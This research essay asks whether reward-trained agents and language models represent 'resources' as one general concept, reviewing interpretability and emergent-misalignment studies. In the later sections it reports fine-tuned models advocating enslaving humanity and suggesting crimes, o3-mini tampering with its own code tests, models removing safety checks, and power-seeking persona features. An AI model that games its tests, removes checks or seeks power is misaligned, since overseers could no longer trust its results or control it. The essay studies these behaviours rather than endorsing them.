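The probe in the second step should recognise the form under test wherever the table predicts a fall. If the network represents resources in a few groups, the key and the permission respond because each was in training when the experimenters tested the other. The pass is in the same group because it also gives access. The helper robot fits none of the groups, so it best tests whether the agent would seek kinds of resources it had never used to earn a reward.

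The new objects, the pass and the robot, are also better evidence than the original four because they have never earned the agent anything, so it can't have learnt local values for them. By contrast, a network could have a shared feature and still choose coins mainly because of a local feature for coins, which the edit wouldn't touch. The agent's preference for coins might then fall only from 90 mazes in 100 to 80, instead of to about 50.

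Two controls are necessary. Random edits of the same size should have little effect; otherwise the falls could just mean that the edit damaged the network. After the targeted edit, the agent should also still choose a high-reward delivery over a low-reward one when both are equally easy to reach. If the edit removes that preference along with the others, the direction probably represented expected reward.

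The experimenters should repeat all of this with several separately trained networks, since their representations may differ. They should also train some agents that learn what their task is at the start. If the sceptics are right, these agents should have no shared feature for all resources.

A preference for useful things doesn't show that the agent values them for their own sake. To test whether it does, the experimenters could offer the same choices after the last delivery, when nothing more can earn a reward and fetching an object uses up battery. If the agent still fetched the helper robot, and stopped when the experimenters edited the shared direction, that would be strong evidence that it had come to value resources in general.

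## What networks trained on reward have been found to represent

These studies bear on resources only indirectly. The researchers had other purposes, and none of them gave one agent coins, keys, permissions and room to move and then looked for a feature covering all four. Some results suggest that training on reward leads a network to represent different-looking things similarly, while others suggest that it keeps their representations separate or even splits a single concept into several representations.

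### Different-looking situations with similar prospects

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues reported that their Atari-playing network, which was trained on reward, represented some different-looking game situations similarly when their expected reward was similar. But any network that estimates expected reward has to do some of this near its output, whether or not the situations involve resources, so the result doesn't show whether a network groups resources together.

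Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found what they call abstract representations in feedforward networks, which have no loops, after the networks had learnt several tasks. These representations let a learner apply what it has learnt in one context to others, which is what cross-condition generalization tests for. They emerged both in reinforcement learning and in supervised learning, where the network is given the right answers, and they let the networks learn new tasks from a few examples.

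This supports the expectation that agents trained on many tasks will form general features. But machine-learning researchers also call such representations "disentangled", meaning that each underlying variable has its own direction. Disentangling resources could therefore mean keeping them separate. Suppose the parcel agent trains on a lift task, in which a coin is worth 2 and a key 1, and a storeroom task, in which a coin is worth 1 and a key 2. Two coins and a key are worth 5 in the lift task and 4 in the storeroom task, while two keys alone are worth 2 and 4. A network that stored only the storeroom total would record 4 for both combinations and get the lift task wrong.

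The network therefore has to store two numbers, and the simplest way is to use one direction for coins and another for keys. A decoder for coins trained on situations without keys would also work on situations with keys. The representation would be abstract in Johnston and Fusi's sense but contain no feature for resources. A single direction for the total would be enough only if the relative value of coins and keys were the same in every task, as it would be if the agent could always swap one for the other.

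### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a firmer reason to expect capable agents to have information about their options. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learnt a predictive model of its environment. This model estimates the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given next situation.

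Their agent takes a goal as one of its inputs. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the storeroom and then reaching the lift, and the number of steps is its depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

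If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.75 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 2, 0.25 for depth 10 and 0.11 for depth 50. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain more accurate models.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, suppose a sticky lock opens on 70% of tries. Before trying it ten times, the agent must commit either to the lock opening at least seven times or to it opening fewer than seven times. The first goal has about a 65% chance of success, so a capable agent chooses it. If the experimenter raises the threshold to eight, that chance falls to about 38% and the agent switches to the other goal. From the switch, an observer can infer that the lock opens about 70% of the time, without looking inside the network.

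Anyone with such a model can work out which outcomes the agent can reach from any situation by following the model's transitions. So if the agent can plan well with keys, coins and permissions, its policy must contain enough information to calculate how many options each of them adds. This counts against the idea that a highly capable agent might lack information about what its resources make possible.

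The theorem doesn't imply that the network has a feature for resources. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. In the parcel agent's model, "the key opens the storeroom" and "a coin moves the lift" would be separate entries. The theorem doesn't require the network to add up what the key and the coin make possible, and like the theorems about optimal policies, it would hold even if the policy were a lookup table.

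The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If a door opens by itself one time in a hundred, the maximum error for an agent with n = 50 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.02, so its policy could be consistent with a model in which the door never opens by itself. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy need not contain any information about these probabilities if the agent pursues only immediate outcomes.

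They also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the average error of the extracted model was still low. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent could handle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything. It also shows that less general agents contain a model, since the proof needs only deep goals that combine two different subgoals.

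The theorem covers new goals only in an unchanged environment, which is its main gap for the worry about new forms of resource. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a light comes on whenever the storeroom door opens. The agent can achieve any goal involving the door and the light without knowing which controls the other, because they always change together. It needs to know this only if someone rewires the building. Likewise, an agent could excel at every goal involving coins and keys and have no information about a pass it has never seen.

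### Why surplus keys fit a local feature

An agent can contain information about its options and still act on something simpler. In the Keys and Chests environment, Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio of keys to chests between training and testing, and the agent kept collecting keys after it had enough to open every chest. A feature that responds only to keys is enough to explain this behavior.

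Suppose each training maze has 4 keys and 8 chests, and each test maze has 8 keys and 4 chests. The ratios come from the study, but these numbers are invented. Opening a chest earns a reward of 1 and uses up a key. Suppose also that the agent has learnt to value any key it sees at 1. The comparison of values below ignores discounting.

| Maze | Keys held | Chests unopened | True value of another key | Value from the key feature |
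|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Test | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

At every point in the training maze, unopened chests outnumber the agent's keys by at least four. Another key is therefore always worth having, and nothing in training corrects the fixed value. The mistake appears only in the test maze, once the agent has as many keys as there are chests.

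A feature for options would instead track the number of chests the agent can open, which is the smaller of its key count and the number of chests left. With four of each, a fifth key would not let the agent open another chest, so an agent acting on this feature would go straight to the chests. The agent's actual behaviour fits better with valuing keys than with valuing what keys make possible. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were also easier to learn to pursue, because the agent comes across them more often than it earns rewards.

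Over-collecting keys is evidence only against a feature that accurately tracks the agent's current options. A network might still learn a rougher feature for "objects that have been useful", which would respond to coins as well as keys and would keep responding to surplus keys. The game has only one form of resource, so the experiment doesn't test whether a feature learned for one form would carry over to others.

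Other results from the same study show how strongly the learned value can depend on details. In one maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour therefore influenced its choice more than shape did, the reverse of the result with Brown and Young's agents. Both properties had predicted reward equally well in training, so reward alone didn't determine which one the agents would follow.

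In CoinRun, the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin, but Langosco and colleagues found that the coin's presence made no significant difference to the agent's value estimate at any stage of the level. They compared 950 images with and without a coin. In training, the coin had always been at the end of the level, so being near the end predicted reward well enough. If a network doesn't need to value the coin itself, it also doesn't need a general feature for resources wherever local features predict reward equally well.

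### Carrying a role over to new objects

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing whether networks learn what a thing is for. It used OpenLock, a virtual escape room in which an agent must move levers in the right order before it can push open a door. In some rooms, one lever frees two others, and either of these unlocks the door. In others, either of two levers frees a third, which unlocks the door. A lever that frees others is a resource in the broad sense. New rooms kept the same structure but rearranged the levers, so levers in different positions filled the same roles.

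Edmonds and colleagues tested six standard algorithms that learn from reward without building an explicit model of the environment. They trained the networks on six rooms with three working levers each, then moved them to five rooms with four. Three of the algorithms could solve four-lever rooms when trained on them from the start. But practice on three-lever rooms helped in only one case, an algorithm called A2C in rooms where one lever frees the rest. In every other case, the networks did worse than with no practice.

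This happened even though the networks had far more practice than people. They went through the six training rooms 200 times, with up to 700 attempts per visit, or up to 840,000 attempts in all. People saw each room once and had up to 30 attempts, yet they carried over what they had learnt. Edmonds and colleagues also designed an agent to consider explicit hypotheses about which levers control which, and it carried over what it had learnt too.

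The format of the input helps explain the failure. The network received 16 binary numbers, giving the position and colour of each of seven levers and the state of the door and its lock. The lever that frees the others might be in the third slot in one room and the sixth in the next, so a habit such as "push the third lever" doesn't transfer between rooms. Nothing in the input identifies the right lever until the agent tries it. The network could also recognise each room by its pattern of grey and white levers, so with only six rooms it could learn a separate habit for each.

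OpenLock therefore supports the sceptics' view of agents trained on a few fixed rooms. The networks apparently didn't learn a reusable role, even though it would have helped them. But all the means in the game were levers, so the study couldn't test whether a network would group means that look different. It also measured only performance and didn't look for features inside the networks.

A network can have a good feature and still fail to benefit from it later. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, trained networks on three Atari games, Berzerk, Krull and River Raid. They copied the first two or four of a trained network's five layers into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on the same game or a different one. They froze the copied layers in some runs and let training change them in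 others.

Across 111 runs, the copied layers made almost no difference in Berzerk, mostly helped in Krull and did harm in River Raid. Layers trained on Berzerk helped a network learn Krull, but not vice versa.

Tyo and Lipton copied four layers from a network that played River Raid well and froze them in a new network, which then couldn't learn to play even the same game. Those layers contained everything needed to play well, since the original network had only an output layer after them. So the poor transfer in OpenLock doesn't prove that the networks lacked a feature for the lever's role. Successful transfer doesn't prove that a network represents anything as general as a resource either, because the copied layers in Krull might have helped by detecting edges or movement.

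Agents transfer skills between tasks more easily when researchers build in a shared format for describing situations. In *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) describe situations by predictions of a set of outcomes that is the same in every task, so two situations that look different can have the same description if their predicted outcomes match. Their agents learnt skills in this format from demonstrations, and the skills considerably sped up learning in new tasks. The result shows why a network would benefit from representing things by what they make possible. But the researchers chose the outcomes and the format, so it can't show that training on reward alone would produce such representations.

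### One concept in several pieces

A network can also behave perfectly without a unified representation of the concept behind its behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so researchers can also draw any internal unit's output as a picture and see how the network builds the skull layer by layer.

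One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, with no fixed target. The other started with random weights and learnt by gradient descent to copy that skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, but the networks produce them very differently. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one particular weight moves the mouth up or down without affecting the rest of the skull. In the other network, symmetry seems to appear only at the output, after 12 layers of disorganised patterns, and changing almost any weight distorts the picture.

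Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of representation "fractured" and "entangled". In a fractured representation, separate mechanisms do the same job in different contexts. Their hypothetical example is a network that counts bricks with one mechanism and apples with another. In an entangled representation, mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other, so changing the hair in a picture might also change the leaves in the background.

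The parcel agent's network could be fractured in a similar way. One part might calculate whether a coin is worth a detour, and another might do the same calculation for keys. The skull result makes this more plausible, because gradient descent didn't use the skull's symmetry even though it affects the whole picture, and the common role of coins and keys is much harder to see in the input.

Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they divided up its activity another way and when they changed its weights in random directions. Random weight changes altered the bred skull in meaningful ways. These checks matter because tidy features spread over many units could look disorganised when a researcher draws one unit at a time. The disorder also appeared in a more standard type of network.

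They suspect that the order of learning matters. The ancestors of the bred skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on that symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull learnt the two halves separately. This fits Ngo's view that the path of training matters more than the optimum. When earlier researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce its pictures as fixed targets, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. The problem may therefore come from aiming at a single target rather than from gradient descent, in which case training on one fixed reward might cause it too.

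However, these networks weren't trained on reward, and each had to draw only one picture. A fractured solution doesn't hurt performance there, because the network never has to draw a new skull. Kumar and colleagues ask, but don't answer, what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical, or it might just accumulate more separate pieces.

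Entanglement also complicates the proposed test, which edits a direction found from some forms of resource and checks the effect on another form. In an entangled network, editing a direction found from keys and permissions could change the agent's preference for coins just by interfering with it. This is another reason to compare the edit's effect with that of random edits.

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of a concept represented in several pieces. The researchers examined an agent trained on reward to play CoinRun and found features for objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they changed the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws, the share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the buzzsaw feature affected behaviour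 and was specific to buzzsaws.

But when the buzzsaws were invisible, the unedited network failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The edit caused only about two-fifths as many failures, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. If a network detects even one kind of object in several ways, its representation of resources may not be a single feature that developers can find and remove.

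### What kind of variety training would need

Hilton and colleagues also hypothesised that a network tends to develop features people can understand for some aspect of its environment, such as the objects in it or the rules they follow, if and only if that aspect varies enough in training. They call this the diversity hypothesis. A network can memorise a few examples, but when it sees many, it has to find something that works for new ones.

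They tested this by training CoinRun agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels. They trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features made sense. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
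| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so success in training did not reveal the difference. When trained on only 100 levels, the network appeared to have memorised how long each level took, and it used irrelevant background objects to do so.

Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear.

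A feature that responds only to keys would be easy to interpret, but it wouldn't be shared across different objects. For resources, what matters is which aspect of the environment varies. CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels but keeps the game's rules the same. The readable features were all for objects that appear in those layouts, while the features in later layers seemed to be mixtures of objects that were hard to make sense of. By the same reasoning, a network should develop a feature for what objects make possible only if that varies during training.

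The later experiments by Langosco and colleagues fit this reasoning, although they measured which goal an agent pursued, not how readable its features were. Their agents trained on 100,000 levels, as many as the most varied training in the table, but the Keys and Chests agent still collected keys it didn't need. The levels differed in layout, but keys were scarce in all of them. In CoinRun, the variety that mattered was in the coin's position, and placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it.

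Adding the right kind of variety doesn't always work so quickly. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there.

Objects had few different uses in these games. CoinRun had many layouts but one goal and a handful of object types, Keys and Chests had one form of resource, and OpenLock had six training rooms. The diversity hypothesis therefore would not predict a feature for resources in agents trained on any of them, and failing to find one would be weak evidence about whether an agent trained on thousands of different tasks has one.

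Changing only the appearance of objects probably wouldn't be enough. Hilton and colleagues retrained their CoinRun agent with randomly generated pictures for the objects, but this didn't improve one of their methods for visualising features. They concluded that variety may matter only relative to what the task requires, and in CoinRun the agent could still rely on simple visual shortcuts. Changing the key's colour every day would encourage the parcel agent to learn a feature for keys of any colour. To encourage a feature for whatever gives access, the developers would have to replace the key with a badge, a door code or a robot that holds the door open, and make deliveries depend on working out what each one does.

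## What networks trained on human text already contain

Language models learn a great deal before they receive any reward, because developers first train them to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. That text includes the word "resources" in budgets, game manuals and history books, usually next to examples. An agent in a maze has no such text and must learn from its own experience that a coin and a key have something in common.

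### The grouping comes with the words

The sentence "We couldn't complete the bridge because we ran out of" could plausibly continue with money, time, steel, workers or goodwill. Whichever word appears, the text that follows tends to describe much the same things, such as a delay, a request for more, or an argument about who wasted it. A network could learn this pattern separately for each word, but a feature covering all five would let it learn the pattern once.

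English also has smaller groups, marked by the verbs people use. People spend, save and waste money, time and energy, but they grant, deny and revoke permissions and access. This resembles the division suggested for the parcel agent between things that run out and things that open something. Words such as "resources", "means" and "power" cover both groups. A network trained on text could therefore learn a few groups, a general category that includes them, or both.

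Language models are poor evidence about natural abstractions because they learn human categories from text. A language model will learn to use the word "jade" for two minerals with different structures because people do. If it also has a feature for resources, that may be because the grouping reflects structure in the world or just because people talk that way, and the feature looks the same in both cases. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need networks that learnt from something other than human writing.

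When Wentworth first proposed testing his hypothesis, he agreed with one reader's version of this point, that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural if influential agents use it, because it then helps to predict distant events. Another reader pointed out that a network trained on pictures with English captions has to learn English-language concepts to predict the captions well. People budget, tax, ration and license things as resources, so a network that predicts what people will do has to keep track of what they count as a resource. The concept could therefore be useful in a world with people even if no learner other than humans would have invented it.

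OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, has a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, sketches of him and the written word "spider". The photographs and the written word have almost nothing in common as patterns of pixels, but captions link them. If the parcel agent had read about buildings before it worked in one, it might already link the yellow key and the letters "rw" in a similar way.

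Where the concept came from matters much less for the worry about AI systems that want resources in general. A network could learn to value resources just as well with a concept it took from people as with one it discovered itself. For agents trained only on reward, the weak point in the argument was whether they would represent the concept, and human text may supply that representation.

### Looking for the category

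Researchers often search for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Here h is the activity in one layer, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each a gives the strength of one feature. Training makes almost all the a's zero for any given text. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

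Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention among the findings of similar earlier work representations of a landmark (the Golden Gate Bridge), a state of mind (desperation), and a situation (being under evaluation). The commentary *J-Space* (2026) notes that Anthropic's earlier study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that serve several languages.

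However, it is easier for a feature to generalize across languages than across forms of resource. "Money" and the French "argent" name the same thing and appear in texts about the same kinds of purchases and debts, while money and an edit permission are different things that play a similar role. A feature could therefore respond to money in forty languages without responding to other resources.

Gurnee and colleagues use a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which starts from the model's vocabulary. For each token (a word or part of a word), it finds the direction in the model's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later on. The calculation measures how a small change in one layer would change the final layer,

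J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer],

and averages the result over positions in the text and a thousand prompts. The averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say when its activity points in a given direction, whatever it is reading. Researchers can then rank the whole vocabulary at any moment and see which words come out on top.

The lens's top words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted. In another case, the lens showed that the model had recognised some search results as a prompt injection, which is text planted to take control of a model. Like a resource, a prompt injection is defined by what it does, and two prompt injections may have no words in common. So language models form at least some role-like concepts, which is evidence against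 the idea that networks can group things only by appearance.

The words "leverage" and "manipulation" came up in tests of the model's alignment, even when its output didn't mention them. "Leverage" is probably the closest to a resource concept in these results, since a secret, a debt and a signature can all give one person power over another. But Gurnee and colleagues were studying strategic deliberation, not whether the same direction also responds to money or a spare key.

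Listing the lens's directions also can't settle that question, because the lens assigns a direction to every token. It will produce separate directions for "money", "access" and "resources" however the model organises them. The basic lens also misses concepts that take several tokens, such as "room to manoeuvre", though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions that cover phrases.

A better test would use stories in which a character gains a different useful thing each time, such as a spare key, a signed form, a free afternoon or a faster computer, and the text never names the category. In a matching story, the character would gain something similar but useless, such as the key to a demolished house. If "resources" rose in the ranking for all the useful things and none of the useless ones, the model would be grouping the useful things by what they make possible. The lens also lets researchers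 swap the activity along two word directions and leave everything else unchanged. Swapping "resources" with "souvenirs" should then change what the model expects the character to do next, whether the character gained a key or a form.

### Training on bad code and bad advice

Whether later training attaches value to broad concepts or to narrow cues is a separate question. The most relevant evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

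Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They took 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired each with an answer containing a security flaw, and trained GPT-4o on the pairs. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and argued for enslaving humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the request framed it as educational. In the educational case, the flaws were still there and only the apparent reason for them had changed, so the models seem to have responded to what the code implied about whoever would write it.

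In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which is closer to how a means might acquire value. A grader rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in one subject. The model still became misaligned in other subjects, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

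To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity and compared the model before and after the bad training. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The most important, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding activity along its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

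Power comes up in a follow-up study by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which repeated the search in four models with public weights. They picked features whose descriptions looked relevant, amplified them one at a time in well-behaved versions of the models, and measured how often the answers became misaligned.

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers with that feature amplified |
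|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Features chosen at random almost never had this effect. Vetter and colleagues write that most of the successful features share "the pursuit of power and control", with ethical limits treated as obstacles. This sounds much like the general desire that some safety researchers expect.

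But several features share the theme, and they aren't interchangeable. On the same prompt, one of the three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced announcements of world rule, another rules about how men and women should behave, and the third calls for mass action. The features that caused the most misalignment when amplified weren't always the ones that removed it when suppressed. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their ten features had directions more similar to one another than those of random features, but not identical. This looks more like a set of overlapping features than a single feature for power.

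The power these features represent is also largely power over other people. Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models, as a stand-in for training data the companies haven't published, and collected the pages that activated each feature most. Many concerned fictional villains, domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. These subjects have little to do with resources and options in the general sense, such as holding a spare battery or being able to edit a spreadsheet.

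Stories about villains treat a throne, gold and a secret as forms of power, and describe characters who want all of them. To predict what such a character will do next, a model needs some representation of wanting power in any form. So before any reward training, a language model may contain both a general concept of power and a motive to seek it, as part of a character it can imitate.

### Narrow and general solutions

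Models trained on bad medical advice usually become misaligned in other ways too, though they could in principle learn only to give bad medical advice. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues studied why in two 2025 papers, which Wang and colleagues summarise. The first paper produced this broader misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In models with 14 billion parameters, misaligned answers reached 40%, while 99% of answers were still coherent. A very small change to a single weight matrix was enough to produce misalignment. The second paper found a direction in a model's activity by subtracting the average for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it improved many different misaligned models. Besides this general direction, there were separate ones for specific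 kinds of misbehaviour.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions directly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's group concluded that the general solution is much easier to reach, on measures of efficiency and stability.

Training can strengthen an existing broad feature more than a narrower one. Suppose a unit of weight on a broad "bad advice" feature raises the score of the trained answers by 2, and a unit on a feature specific to medicine raises it by 0.5. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so the broad feature's weight grows four times as fast, and each unit of that weight also raises the score four times as much. The broad feature therefore supplies 16/17 of the improvement, or about 94%, even though the medical feature would have been enough to fit the training data.

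Ngo and colleagues' argument about simplicity also relied on the network already having a broad feature. The misalignment results show that training can use such a feature, but they don't show that a broad resource feature exists or that it would be strong enough to outweigh the features for particular resources.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make training settle on a narrower solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under various learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps rises and falls. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour outside that task for the same or lower error on the training data. This is only weak support for the general solution, because schedules give crude control over what a network learns and the study tried just one narrow task. They also note that the runs may have reached different solutions that all cause bad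 behaviour outside the task.

Other results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the general solution is rather patchy. After the bad training, the model answered some test questions much worse than others. They could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmless the answers were from the model's activity when it read each question before that training. The training also shifted the activity for test questions in directions similar to those for the training questions, and the similarity tended to be greater where the two kinds of question had overlapped more beforehand.

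If resources work this way, then value learnt from coins would spread easily to a bank balance, less easily to battery charge and perhaps hardly at all to a door code. That would be a version of the middle position in which no group of resources has a sharp boundary.

Cheating on tests is a closer parallel to acquiring resources than giving bad advice is, because a model cheats as a means to reward. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learnt to tamper with the tests for its own code and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of similar cheating. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although the toxic persona feature became somewhat more active in GPT-4o. The cheating did spread to related kinds of dishonesty. Both models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't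 have, and more often removed safety checks when given the chance.

If several forms of a behaviour share a feature, training against one form should weaken the others. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and retrained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, but at the end of retraining it was still more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code. This suggests that the original training had taught the model a narrow coding habit as well as a broad tendency towards misalignment, and that retraining removed much less of the habit. By the same logic, a developer who trained an agent out of hoarding in general might find that it still hoards a particular item, such as keys.

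*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about quick recoveries. In its experiments too, a few good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but this depended largely on a difference in answer length. With the lengths equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. OpenAI's result may not share this flaw, but superficial properties of the data evidently have a large influence on such experiments.

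### A villain is not a want for resources

A sceptic about resources can accept nearly all of this. In these experiments, the models generalised by taking on a character. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it. The rest of those characters' behaviour then appears too. The written reasoning of some models trained with reward mentioned such a character, for example a "bad boy persona". The model that recommended robbing a bank was giving a user terrible advice about money, but this isn't evidence that the model was trying to get money itself.

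Vetter and colleagues found evidence that training a model on text about such characters isn't enough to bring them out. They trained models on web pages that strongly activated the misalignment features, after tidying the pages and adding a suitable question to each. The models mostly became incoherent and gave few clearly misaligned answers. The researchers also trained models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages. Gemma 3 then gave up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such training may tie an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than create a new one.

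They couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference. Zhang and colleagues found evidence for the format. They trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. But Wang and colleagues tried ten human-written datasets on GPT-4o and found less than 1% misalignment once they excluded models that had become incoherent.

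If character is what matters, rewarding a network for obtaining permissions could strengthen any of several characters found in human text. One is the tyrant who collects power and never gives it up. Another is the administrator who asks for access to a file, makes the change and hands the access back. Both would obtain the permission in training and earn the same reward. Which one the training strengthens could depend on details such as the stated reason for a task, just as the educational framing made training on insecure code harmless. Knowing that a network represents resources, and even a character who craves them, is therefore not enough to predict what the agent will do.

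Yet an agent that took on the tyrant's character would be dangerous for much the same reason as in the original worry. It could pursue a form of access it had never met in training, because it would know from text why a tyrant would want it. The two cases differ in where the want is stored. Suppressing the persona feature should stop the cruel remarks and any hoarding that came from the character, but not hoarding that came from a value on resources. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Vetter and colleagues gave their models anything to hoard, so they couldn't make this comparison.

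Their main tests also measure what models write in reply to questions. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts, five of them about power, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent towards people or promotes something illegal or unethical, but not if it merely expresses a desire for more power. A model could therefore score zero even if every answer said it wanted more access and computing time, while another could get a high score entirely from dangerous health advice.

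Vetter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade 30 answers to each of eight questions, so each percentage point represents between two and three answers. They acknowledge criticism that this standard procedure is unrealistic and sensitive to design details. In another study with the same set-up, however, two human graders each agreed with the automatic grader on more than 90% of answers. This agreement doesn't show that a model with tools would act on its misaligned answers.

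### When an agent acquires access during a task

Watching what agents do avoids that problem, but the same behavior can have several causes. Suppose the parcel agent is a language model with tools, and its developers ask it to rearrange tomorrow's deliveries. It asks for permission to edit the schedule and gets it. An agent with a general goal of gaining access would do this, but so would an agent whose only goal is to finish the job, one that imitates what office workers do in its training text, and one with a local habit of requesting permissions because they helped before.

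The request is therefore almost no evidence that the agent has a general want for access. Suppose an observer initially puts the chance of that want at 10%. If agents with the want would make the request 95% of the time and other agents 90% of the time, seeing it raises the estimate to 10.5%. Suppose instead that the agent has finished the job and asks for a permission it has no use for. If 60% of agents with the want would do that and only 5% of the others, the estimate rises from 10% to 57%.

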